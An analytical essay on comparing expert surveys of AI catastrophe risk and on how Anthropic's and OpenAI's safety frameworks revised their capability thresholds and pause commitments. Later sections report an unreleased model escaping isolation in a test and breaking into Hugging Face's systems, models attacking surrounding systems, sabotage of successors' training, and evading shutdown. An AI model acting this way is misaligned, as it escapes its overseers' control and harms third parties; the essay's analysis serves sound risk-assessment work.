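An estimate for one outcome limits the estimate for another only when one outcome includes the other. Extinction is one form of "extinction or disempowerment", so nobody should give the first a higher probability than the second. The Summit's outcome and LEAP's only overlap, so neither figure sets a limit on the other. Only LEAP's includes a pandemic that kills a fifth of humanity, and only the Summit's includes a machine takeover that kills no one.

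Converting an estimate for one question into an estimate for another requires a ratio from people who answered both. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, gave the matching figure for extinction as 3% in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), which makes the ratio 4. For superforecasters, the ratio was nearly 6 for the 2100 deadline but 100 for the 2030 deadline, so a ratio taken from another group or deadline could be badly wrong.

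The thresholds in the Delphi study and LEAP are even further apart, because the Delphi study's million deaths is about 1/800 of LEAP's tenth of humanity. If the chance of a disaster killing at least *x* people is proportional to *x*⁻ᵃ, the Delphi study's 21.5% becomes 0.8% for LEAP's outcome with *a* = 0.5, and 0.03% with *a* = 1. LEAP's median expert gave 0.08% by 2030 under slow progress and 1% under rapid progress, so whether the two groups agree depends on *a*.

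Even plentiful data may not settle that choice. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal extended a trend fitted to over 13,000 terrorist attacks and got a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction from terrorism within 50 years. titotal advised readers not to take the number seriously, since a slight bend in the trend would make it 1,000 times smaller.

LEAP's forecasts can be compared more closely with the Delphi study's on financial damage, because both use a threshold of $100 billion. LEAP's forecasts for an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage imply a probability of about 16% by 2031, a quarter of the 62% for 2050. The Delphi study's catastrophe has a far higher threshold for deaths, so LEAP's event should be more likely. Yet the Delphi experts put the probability of catastrophe from just one of their 24 risks at 21.5%.

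They may have been more worried, but their definition also included damage to democracy and rights that LEAP's event leaves out. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the different kinds of harm on their scale may not be equally severe. They raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot because some AI risks already cost more than $10 billion a year.

### Deadline

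The usual conversion between deadlines assumes that the risk is the same every year. If *p* is the probability of catastrophe within *T* years, the probability within a shorter period of *t* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*t*/*T*)

Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, used this formula to turn the tournament's forecasts for 2100 into annual risks. LEAP makes it possible to check the assumption, because its experts gave separate answers for three dates. From the middle of 2026, 2050 is 24.5 years away and 2100 is 74.5. The 10% that the median expert gave for 2100 under rapid progress therefore implies

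1 − 0.9^(24.5/74.5) ≈ 3.4%

by 2050, but the panel said 5%.

| Scenario | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid progress, panel's answer | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Rapid progress, constant annual risk | 0.6% | 3.4% | 10% |
| Slow progress, panel's answer | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Slow progress, constant annual risk | 0.12% | 0.7% | 2% |

Under rapid progress, the panel's answers imply a risk of about 0.2% a year until 2050 and half that afterwards. Under slow progress, the annual risk is highest between 2030 and 2050. The formula's estimate for 2030 is too low in one scenario and too high in the other, so no standard correction would fix it.

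The estimated annual risk may fall because panellists expect the most danger around the time very capable AI arrives. But it should also fall for anyone who is unsure whether AI is dangerous at all, because each year of survival makes it less likely that AI is dangerous.

Over longer periods the formula can be badly wrong. Karger described a later project that brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The sceptics gave a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, and the worried group gave 25%. At constant annual risk, those figures imply about 1% and 98% over 1,000 years. When the organisers asked about a broader set of disasters over 1,000 years, the sceptics said 30% and the worried group 40%. The broader definition may have raised the sceptics' number, but it can't explain why the worried group's was so far below 98%. This suggests that much of their disagreement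 was about when AI would become dangerous.

An answer to a question with no deadline, such as AI Impacts' main one, gives only an upper limit on the risk the same person sees within a fixed period. As AI Impacts points out, someone who sees a 5% risk within 100 years must see at least a 5% risk overall. An overall estimate of 5%, though, may include risk from after those 100 years.

### Condition

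Readers can convert a conditional estimate to an unconditional one if the same person also estimates how likely the condition is and how large the risk would be without it. Surveys rarely collect all three numbers.

An estimate that assumes a condition can be much higher than the same person's overall estimate. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports matched answers from 89 people who heard a talk and a two-sided conversation about AI risk at a Harvard event in March 2026. Their median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, assuming AI development goes unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. Suppose one of them says 70%, thinks there is a 40% chance that development will be unimpeded, and puts the risk at 10% if it isn't. Her overall estimate is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 10% = 34%, the same as the mean answer at the Summit.

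A risk estimate can be conditional on a system's capability or on its safeguards. LEAP's scenarios varied capability without specifying safeguards, whereas the Delphi study varied safeguards without specifying capability. The Delphi experts first assumed "business as usual", then assumed that governments and organisations made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. With those efforts, the average probability of catastrophe fell from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities and from 16.6% to 7% for competition between developers.

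Someone who shared these averages and would tolerate a 15% risk over five years would therefore object to both developments without the new precautions, but to neither with them. Saeri and colleagues kept the description of the precautions short to avoid steering the answers, and they accept that experts may have pictured different policies. A study that crossed LEAP's capability scenarios with specific safeguards would measure *r*(*c*, *s*) much better than either study did.

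### Population

Reweighting a sample, as LEAP's organisers do, can adjust for a difference in population if the people in each group who replied think like those who didn't. But it can't add opinions that nobody in the sample holds. The lowest answer at the Summit was 5%, which was the median answer among AI Impacts' researchers. The Summit's median would fall to 5% only if almost all the weight went to its least worried respondents. Critics of the Summit survey also noted that its organisers had invited people partly for their shared outlook.

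It would be fairer to compare similar people across the two surveys. About 10% of AI Impacts' 2023 respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts reports that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave risk estimates similar to or somewhat higher than everyone else's. Interest alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the gap between 5% and 25%.

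The group of people answering can also change within a single survey. The Delphi experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. These specialists may worry more than most about their own subject, and a difference between two risks' ratings could partly reflect who rated them.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

The form in which people give their answers can affect risk estimates more than any difference discussed so far. Alongside the tournament, its organisers asked 912 college graduates, recruited online, to estimate the risk of extinction by 2100 as a percentage. The median was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

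The team then recontacted people from the same sample and showed them a list of events with known probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Participants were asked to estimate the risk of extinction by filling in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The AI estimate was 600,000 times lower than the earlier 2%.

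The team had changed the form of the answer and the examples on the page, and people were answering for a second time, so any of these could have contributed. titotal blames anchoring, the tendency to stay near whatever numbers come to mind first, and notes that it could work in both directions. "1 in X" brings to mind lotteries and lightning, while percentages bring to mind everyday events with a probability of at least 1%.

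People may also choose a number to express a feeling. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), "1 in 20" generally sounds riskier than 5%. Someone who wants to say "possible but very unlikely" would need to give a smaller probability as "1 in X" than as a percentage.

Karger said that when the team removed the rarest events from the list in a follow-up, several people chose the lowest number that remained. They seem to have meant "as unlikely as anything here". Officials may use percentages just as loosely. Karger recalled that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI and put the risk of extinction at about 15%.

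Critics have used the experiment to argue that AI researchers who answer 5% mean something far smaller. Besides its points about rounding and the many answers of 10% or more, AI Impacts replies that the effect has appeared only once, to its knowledge, and that nobody has shown the lower answers to be more accurate. It adds that people who have thought a lot about AI should have come across comparisons with other rare events, yet their estimates are no lower.

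The last argument is weaker than it looks, because worried people have more reason to keep thinking about the subject. LEAP's median of 0.08% for 2030 is better support, since it shows that at least some experts will give estimates well below 1%. But when Karger spoke in 2024, the team had not repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters, and until someone does, we can't convert answers from one format to the other. A survey team could work out a conversion for its own respondents by randomly assigning half to answer in percentages and half as "1 in X", with and without the list of events. To measure a shift, it must at least use the same format each time.

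### Means, medians and odds

Analysts commonly average people's estimates using the mean, the median or the geometric mean of odds. They can't convert one of these averages into another without the individual answers. To calculate the geometric mean of odds, they turn each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiply the odds of all *n* people, take the *n*th root and turn the result back into a probability.

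Suppose five experts answer the same question in two years, and only the first and last change their minds.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Expert 5 | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 40% | 11.6% | 5% | 5.7% |
| Second year | 0.01% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 60% | 15.4% | 5% | 2.7% |

The mean rises, the median stays the same and the geometric mean halves. The mean depends on changes in percentage points, so the fifth expert's 20-point increase has the largest effect on it. The geometric mean depends on ratios, so it falls mainly because the first expert's estimate dropped a hundredfold. No single average shows that the group has become more divided.

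For the tournament's forecasts of extinction from AI, Grilo found that the highest of the usual averages was about 22 times the lowest. Seven of the 163 forecasts were exactly zero, and a single zero makes the geometric mean of odds zero unless the analyst removes or adjusts it. The most common answer can also mislead, as in Rethink Priorities' results, where it was about 1% while the median was about 15%.

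Researchers also have to choose between percentage points and ratios when they measure whether two groups are converging. During the tournament, experts' estimate of the risk of AI-caused extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank by more than half in percentage points, but the experts' estimate only fell from 12 times the superforecasters' to about eight times.

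### When the same words change their meaning

A simple model shows what measurement invariance requires:

answer = *a* + *b* × belief

Here *a* is a tendency to answer high or low regardless of belief, and *b* is how strongly the answer responds to belief. Invariance means both stay the same across groups and over time, so a change in the average answer reflects a change in the average belief. If *a* rises by three percentage points because the question's wording has come to sound more alarming, the average answer rises by the same amount, even though nobody has changed their mind.

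The phrase "advanced AI" could hide a shift in the danger line because its meaning changes as AI improves. In 2016 it might have brought to mind AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go, or an imagined machine that could hold a conversation. By 2026 people were talking to such machines every day, and "advanced" meant something beyond them. Someone who fears only systems far ahead of the current ones could give the same risk estimate in both years even though her danger line had risen a long way.

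What a question about "future" AI covers also depends on when it is asked. When AI Impacts asked in 2022 about "future AI advances", those included GPT-4, which the same question would no longer cover in 2026. A researcher who thought in 2022 that half of the danger lay in the next four years should have lowered her answer once they passed safely, even if she was just as afraid of what came next.

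HLMI looks more stable because its definition compares machines with human workers, but those workers now use AI. If respondents picture a programmer with an AI assistant, machines have to perform better to qualify as HLMI than they did in 2016. The Summit's organisers avoided some of this drift in their question about artificial general intelligence by defining it as AI able to automate over 90% of the roles in the *2025* economy, which fixes the baseline year.

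Identical wording does not guarantee that a survey question measures the same thing in every wave, and a small edit can sometimes help it do so. AI Impacts has made such edits to questions that had become inaccurate. Each edit preserves the question's meaning but introduces a small break in the series. The team could measure that break by randomly giving half the respondents in one wave the old version and the other half the new one.

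Asking several questions about the same belief can help reveal drift in what a question means to respondents. If the answers to two questions stay level while those to a third climb, the third question's meaning may have changed. Between 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts' mean estimate for an "extremely bad" outcome fell while its mean for extinction or disempowerment hardly moved. Drift is one possible reason, and the small 2022 sample for the extinction or disempowerment question is another. Comparing questions would not reveal drift if all their meanings shifted together.

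Different groups can also interpret the same words differently in the same year. At the Summit, one respondent said a future still shaped by human preferences would not count as disempowerment, even if today's humans were gone. Another wondered how much control most people have over their time even now.

### Shared questions

The easiest way to make the surveys comparable is for each to include one question from another. For example, LEAP could ask its experts the AI Impacts question about extinction or disempowerment, with the original wording and format. Any difference between their answers and those of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed would then come from the people or the date, while any difference from their own answers to LEAP's question would come from the wording.

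If LEAP's experts answered 6% to a question borrowed from AI Impacts and 3% to LEAP's own, an analyst could halve AI Impacts' results to put them on LEAP's scale. This assumes that the wording has the same effect on both groups, which a second shared question could help to check. The borrowed question must also keep its exact wording, because with an adapted question like the Harvard survey's, analysts can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of who was asked.

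Shared questions are worth adding to every survey, since they take respondents about a minute to answer. But they don't measure tolerance, and like any question, they can lose their meaning over time.

### Anchoring vignettes

Another remedy is to describe specific cases and ask people to rate them. King, Murray and colleagues (2004) developed it in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*. They asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that concerned them, and Chinese respondents rated themselves higher. Respondents also rated fictional people in short descriptions called anchoring vignettes. Compared with those ratings, the Mexicans had more say, which showed that the two groups had used the same scale differently.

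In an AI survey, a researcher could rate how advanced three described systems are on a scale from 1 to 10, then use the same scale to rate the best system she expects in five years.

| | 2016 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers questions about a document | 4 | 1 |
| Completes a month-long software project alone | 7 | 4 |
| Runs a research laboratory alone | 9 | 8 |
| Best system she expects in five years | 6 | 6 |

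Her answer is 6 both times. The 2016 answer placed the system she expected below the one that completes a software project, and the 2026 answer placed it above.

The method assumes that people use the scale the same way for the vignettes as for the main question, and that everyone understands the vignettes the same way.

The second assumption is a problem if the scale measures danger. If a researcher rates the software system as less dangerous in 2026, she may be using the scale differently, or she may have learned that such systems did little harm. An analyst who treated her rating as a fixed anchor would remove the change that the survey is meant to detect. Vignettes are therefore better suited to fixing the meaning of "advanced" or "disempowerment" than to correcting estimates of risk. For example, a survey could describe five futures and ask which count as disempowerment.

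### Asking where the line is

The most direct remedy is to describe several systems and ask which would be too dangerous to build. A first draft might read:

> Each system can also do everything the systems listed before it can. Which, if any, would be too dangerous to build?
>
> A. Does a day of routine office work without help.
>
> B. Finds and exploits unknown flaws in well-defended computer networks without help.
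>
> C. Can guide someone with no scientific training through making a biological weapon.
>
> D. Carries out all the research needed to build a more capable successor.
>
> E. Outperforms the best humans at all mental work and can evade attempts to shut it down.

The question looks clear, but so did the one in LEAP's first wave that titotal criticised. The same test works here: take one person's beliefs and work out her answer under each reading. Suppose a respondent accepts a risk below 1% that a system will kill a million people within five years, and holds these beliefs:

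| System | Risk if the company keeps it in the laboratory | Risk if the company releases it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| B | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| C | 0.2% | 4% |
| D | 3% | 6% |
| E | 15% | 20% |

Her line is at D if "build" means train and keep inside the company, and at C if it also includes release. She may answer "none" if she assumes that a reckless rival will otherwise build each system first, at greater risk. The draft fails because the same beliefs produce three different answers.

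It has other faults too. It doesn't say what safeguards are in place, and someone might reject a system because it would destroy jobs. Asking for a single line also assumes that danger rises down the list, but a respondent could object to C while accepting a version of D that refuses to discuss biology. A better draft would ask about each system separately:

> A company plans to train this system next year and keep it on its own premises, using only the safeguards on the attached page. No other developer will build anything similar for five years. Considering only the risk of at least a million deaths, should the company train it? What is the probability that this system would cause at least a million deaths within five years of training?

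With the same beliefs, the respondent can now be consistent only by answering yes to A, B and C and no to D and E. A second version could ask about release, and a third could say that a rival will finish a similar system within a year. If the survey team assigned the versions at random, the difference in answers between the first and third would show how far competition moves where people draw the line.

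The revised question still has flaws. Some respondents will not believe that no rival exists or that the company can keep the system secure, and they will answer for the world they expect. Five years may be too short for some kinds of harm to appear. The survey team should have a few experts think aloud as they answer, as Saeri and colleagues did with six people before settling their severity scale. The team would also have to keep the page of safeguards the same in every wave. It could add a second page listing current safeguards to see how far improved protection had moved the line.

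Together, the two answers give a range for the respondent's risk tolerance, which none of the surveys in the opening table measures. She accepts C at a risk of 0.2% and rejects D at 3%, so the highest risk she will accept lies between those figures. If she accepts D three years later and still puts its risk at 3%, her tolerance has risen. If she accepts D because she now puts its risk at 0.1%, her perceived risk has fallen, and the next question is what evidence changed her mind.

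## Thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks

No survey has yet asked experts which systems would be too dangerous to build, but several AI companies have published partial answers and then revised them. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have since adopted similar ones.

A capability threshold in one of these frameworks has four parts: the ability, the baseline year, the evidence the company requires to decide whether a model has that ability, and the consequence if it does. A company can change each part independently, so a single revision can make a threshold stricter in one respect and looser in another.

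The score at which a company acts depends on its standard of proof as well as its threshold. Suppose the threshold is a score of 50 on a test of some dangerous ability, and the company's estimates of a model's true score have a standard error of 10 points. If the company acts once its best estimate reaches 50, it goes ahead with a model estimated at 49. If it instead requires 95% confidence that the true score is below 50 before going ahead, it acts at an estimate of 50 − 1.645 × 10, or about 34. If the tests become less reliable and the standard error doubles to 20, the company still acts at 50 under the first rule but at about 17 under the second.

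### Anthropic's early versions

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, consisted of if-then promises. If a model had certain abilities, Anthropic would apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Its models at the time required ASL-2, and more dangerous ones would require ASL-3. Anthropic also promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of new models whenever it could not put the safeguards in place in time.

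One ability that originally triggered ASL-3 was autonomous replication and adaptation, which roughly means that a model can copy itself, obtain resources and keep running without human help. In version 2.0 of its policy, released in October 2024, Anthropic turned this trigger into a checkpoint. If a model reached it, Anthropic would test the model further and speed up work on stronger safeguards, but would no longer apply ASL-3 automatically. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company set the original trigger to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. By version 2.0, it believed that these abilities, at the levels it had first considered, "would not necessitate the ASL-3 standard".

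This is a rare case of a company stating in writing that it considers an ability less dangerous than it used to. The changelog cites no experiment or incident as the reason. A record of models replicating without causing harm can't be the reason either, because Anthropic did not apply ASL-3 to any model until May 2025 and so, by its own ratings, had never had a model that could replicate in this way. The change may still be warranted, because a placeholder threshold chosen in a hurry can easily be too low.

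OpenAI made a similar change six months later. In 2023 it had placed a model that could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" at its highest risk level. In April 2025 it moved this ability to a list of subjects for further research, saying it did not yet understand well enough how the harm would come about. The two judgements are not independent, because OpenAI's 2025 framework cites both Anthropic's and Meta's.

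Version 2.0 also changed how Anthropic had to show that a model was below a threshold. Under version 1.0, Anthropic ran preset tests every three months and aimed to leave a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in computing. Under version 2.0, it tested at least every six months and dropped the fixed margin, but had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. The new rule was vaguer, but it placed the burden of proof on Anthropic. The company had found the old rules hard to follow exactly. In a review of its first year, Anthropic (2026) records that one round of tests finished three days late, that some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and that the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin.

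In May 2025, Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards and, in version 2.2 of its safety framework, narrowed the range of threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but it now excluded all sophisticated insiders and any employee compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that would-be weapon makers were more likely to get unguarded answers through a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards) than through theft.

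### Redefining automated AI research

Anthropic added a threshold for AI that does AI research in version 2.0 and has rewritten it several times since.

| Version | Ability named | Baseline | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 (March 2025), lower threshold | "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" | Entry-level staff | Anthropic must show how it has reduced the risk of misaligned models to an acceptable level |
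| 2.1, upper threshold | "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" | AI progress in 2018–2024 | Safeguards beyond ASL-3 |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | "compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year" | AI progress in 2018–2024 | Anthropic pursues published goals; it recommends a "strong argument" for safety to the whole industry but doesn't promise one |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or double the rate of AI progress | The fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much to research | As in 3.0 |

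Anthropic removed the lower threshold as its models were approaching it. On 10 February 2026 it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added that confidently ruling out that it had was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than the company would like. Version 3.0, published two weeks later, included only the higher threshold, so Anthropic's line for automated research rose, judged by the ability it names.

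Two other changes make this look less like complacency. Anthropic had already promised to publish sabotage risk reports for all future models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not they crossed the threshold. Version 3.0 also added a threshold for models that have wide access to sensitive systems and could plausibly sabotage them, for example by interfering with their successors' training. Since the sabotage only has to be plausible, a model can reach this threshold well before it can replace a junior researcher.

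Version 3.4 then defined "double the rate" as two ordinary years' progress in one year. If an ordinary year multiplies effective computing (hardware and algorithms combined) by 9, a year at double the rate multiplies it by 81. To cross the threshold, progress must be twice as fast as it would have been without AI's contribution, and also twice as fast as it ever was before AI contributed much. For example, if chip supplies stalled, progress without AI's help might fall to a factor of 3 a year, and AI's contribution might bring it back up to 9. AI would then have doubled the rate, because two years at a factor of 3 multiply effective computing by 9, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because progress would only have returned to its earlier rate.

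Anthropic argues that progress might continue at the same pace in such a case, whereas the threshold is meant to mark the start of runaway self-improvement. That is a fair reason if the worry is speed, but it also means that the same model could be above the threshold when chips are plentiful and below it when they are scarce, unless the model could replace the entire research staff.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

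Version 3.0 also removed the promise to pause if safeguards fell behind. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. Preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that their risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

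Anthropic gave two other reasons. First, it had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but governments had moved slowly. Second, it might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Anthropic argued that if one careful company stopped under these conditions, the least careful would set the pace of AI development.

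Williams and Freund report a further justification, which is that a company has an incentive not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold if doing so forces it to pause. As the consequences become more severe, the company's ratings reveal less about what its staff believe.

Critics saw the new version of Anthropic's policy as a broken promise. In the post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that "only statements of intent" remain. The post quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. It also quotes an earlier exchange in which Evan Hubinger, now Anthropic's alignment science lead, told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Habryka and thezvi both think the old policy was unworkable, and thezvi would rather see Anthropic abandon it openly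 than break it quietly. They complain that people had relied on the promise when deciding whether to support the company or work there. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, asked readers not to "always be surprised in the same direction", which is the martingale condition applied to beliefs about companies.

Williams and Freund, whose first reaction was also negative, reply that Anthropic has not lowered any safeguard already in place. They add that the promise to pause was never unconditional. Version 1.0 allowed Anthropic to loosen the restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 widened the exception to cover any developer about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

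The reply is correct about version 3.0, but it answers a different question from the one critics were asking. A danger line concerns the next system, and the promise to pause was the part of the policy that applied to models Anthropic had not built yet. For those models the starting point has changed. Under the old policy Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could relax them if competitors did not match them. Now it begins with weaker ones and promises to strengthen them or delay only in certain cases:

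- If it is clearly ahead with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained.
- If every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good.

Neither promise applies to a close race against a careless rival, the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for. Version 3.1 added only that the company remains free to pause anyway.

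Version 3.0 does show unusually clearly how competition affects a company's line. One column of its main table lists what Anthropic thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk "reliably low", and another lists what Anthropic will do regardless. For automated research, the industry column calls for a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. In the company column, Anthropic promises ambitious security projects, full records of AI development and regular tests of how its models behave. The gap between the columns is close to the difference a survey of experts would find between answers about the same system with and without a rival. Anthropic said that it would accept more risk than it thinks safe if the alternative was to fall behind. This is a rise in tolerance, because Anthropic did not say that it considered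 advanced AI less dangerous.

### OpenAI's 2023 and 2025 frameworks

OpenAI has published two versions of its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) and the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The 2025 version lowered some thresholds, raised others and removed one.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion, Critical level | Can "convince almost anyone" to act against their natural interest | No longer tracked |
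| Cybersecurity, Critical level | Develops working attacks on unknown flaws "across all software projects" | Does so "in many hardened real-world critical systems" |
| AI research, Critical level | Does AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding a way to halve the computing needed | Outperforms human research scientists, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
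| What OpenAI rates | The model before safeguards and again after them | The model's ability, with a separate report on the safeguards |
| Condition for release | A rating of "medium" or below after safeguards | For High or Critical models, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe risk |
| Consequence of Critical | No further development unless safeguards bring the rating down to "high" | A halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |

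The cybersecurity threshold became easier to reach. A model that can break into all software can break into many hardened systems, but the reverse isn't necessarily true. OpenAI also kept, in almost the same words, an alternative route to Critical in which the model plans and carries out a new kind of attack from a general goal. The new definition therefore covers every model the old one did, and some others. The AI research threshold became harder to reach, because making research five times as fast for months is a much greater feat than a single discovery that halves computing costs.

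OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk because it did not meet the company's new criteria. Tracked risks now had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A harm counted as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would address persuasion in other ways, such as restricting political campaigning with its products and investigating influence operations.

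thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing, noting that a model able to talk almost anyone into anything could hardly fail to be dangerous. The objection has force at the Critical level. OpenAI had described such a model in 2023 as "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states", and it didn't explain in 2025 which criterion that weapon fails. But the removal does not show that OpenAI now expects less harm from persuasion. It changed which harms the framework covers, so someone tracking the company's danger line has to treat the persuasion series as ending in April 2025 rather than as rising.

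The change in what OpenAI rates is the easiest to misread. In 2023 OpenAI planned to test each model twice, once without safeguards and once with them. It could release a model rated Critical on the first test if the second rating was Medium. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI calls this a "flawed approach", rates only the model's ability and assesses each safeguard separately. Because the 2023 limit of Medium applied to models with safeguards, releasing a model rated Critical under the 2025 rules would not necessarily mean that OpenAI had raised its line by two levels.

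The test for release did weaken, because the old framework defined a medium rating in writing, but the new one does not define "sufficiently minimize". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post published soon afterwards, called the new structure more sensible but objected that it was less of a commitment because OpenAI did not specify how sure it had to be that the safeguards worked.

### Baseline years and the risk that rivals add

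In 2023 OpenAI compared a model's help with weapons to "existing resources", such as textbooks and search engines. It didn't specify a year for those resources, so the comparison could have grown more lenient as search engines began to include AI. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches the High level in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. For AI research, the baseline is how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024. A model meets Anthropic's current threshold for new biological and chemical weapons if it can replace scarce experts whom a team would need in a world with only "the best AI models as of 2023".

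Despite these fixed baselines, both companies consider other developers' current models when deciding what to do about a model that has crossed a threshold. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model with weaker protection. Anthropic can justify going ahead partly by the model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what other companies' models already pose.

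Reasoning of this kind can let the total risk rise in small steps. Suppose a novice with the tools of 2021 has a 1% chance of making a dangerous pathogen. Four companies then release models in turn, and each model raises the chance by one percentage point over the best model already available. The novice's chance is now 5%, so the last model adds four points when measured against the 2021 baseline, even though it adds only one when measured against rival models.

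Both companies have tried to limit this. OpenAI will lower its requirements only if it has rigorously confirmed what the rival did, judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, publicly announces the change and keeps its own protection stronger than the rival's. Under those rules, the second company could not justify a change just by pointing to the first, but "meaningfully" could still allow an increase of a percentage point. Anthropic's board and the trust that oversees the company must approve any decision that depends heavily on marginal risk, and Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms. These acknowledgements could become useful data because they would record perceived risk separately from the decision to accept it.

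### Astra, the first model rated Critical

Scores on OpenAI's tests of cyber ability had been rising quickly for a year. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

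Six months later, on 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. It began to monitor all of Astra's work as an agent and paused internal uses of the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

In July, another of OpenAI's unreleased models had escaped isolation during a cybersecurity test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks, was still holding back its largest planned training run of one kind, and was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the extra computing needed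 for the new monitoring at about 20%.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August and concluded on 1 September that the model did meet the Critical threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws during that test. Working with experts, Astra also took over a computer through a well-protected browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. A browser and an operating system are far from "all software projects", so this evidence would not have been enough under the first route to Critical in the 2023 wording.

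OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, with its most advanced cyber abilities restricted to a small group of testers. It judged that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. Its strongest evidence was a comparison with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful cyber requests disguised to get past its safeguards | 59% | 91.5% |
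| Attacks surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task, with safeguards off | 56% | 0% |

These are large improvements, but they don't show that Astra is less risky than Sol. Sol's refusals failed to stop 41% of disguised requests, and Astra's failed to stop 8.5%, about a fifth as many. If each success did five times as much damage because Astra is better at hacking, the total damage would be about the same. OpenAI has further defences beyond the model's refusals, and it doesn't publish an estimate of the combined risk.

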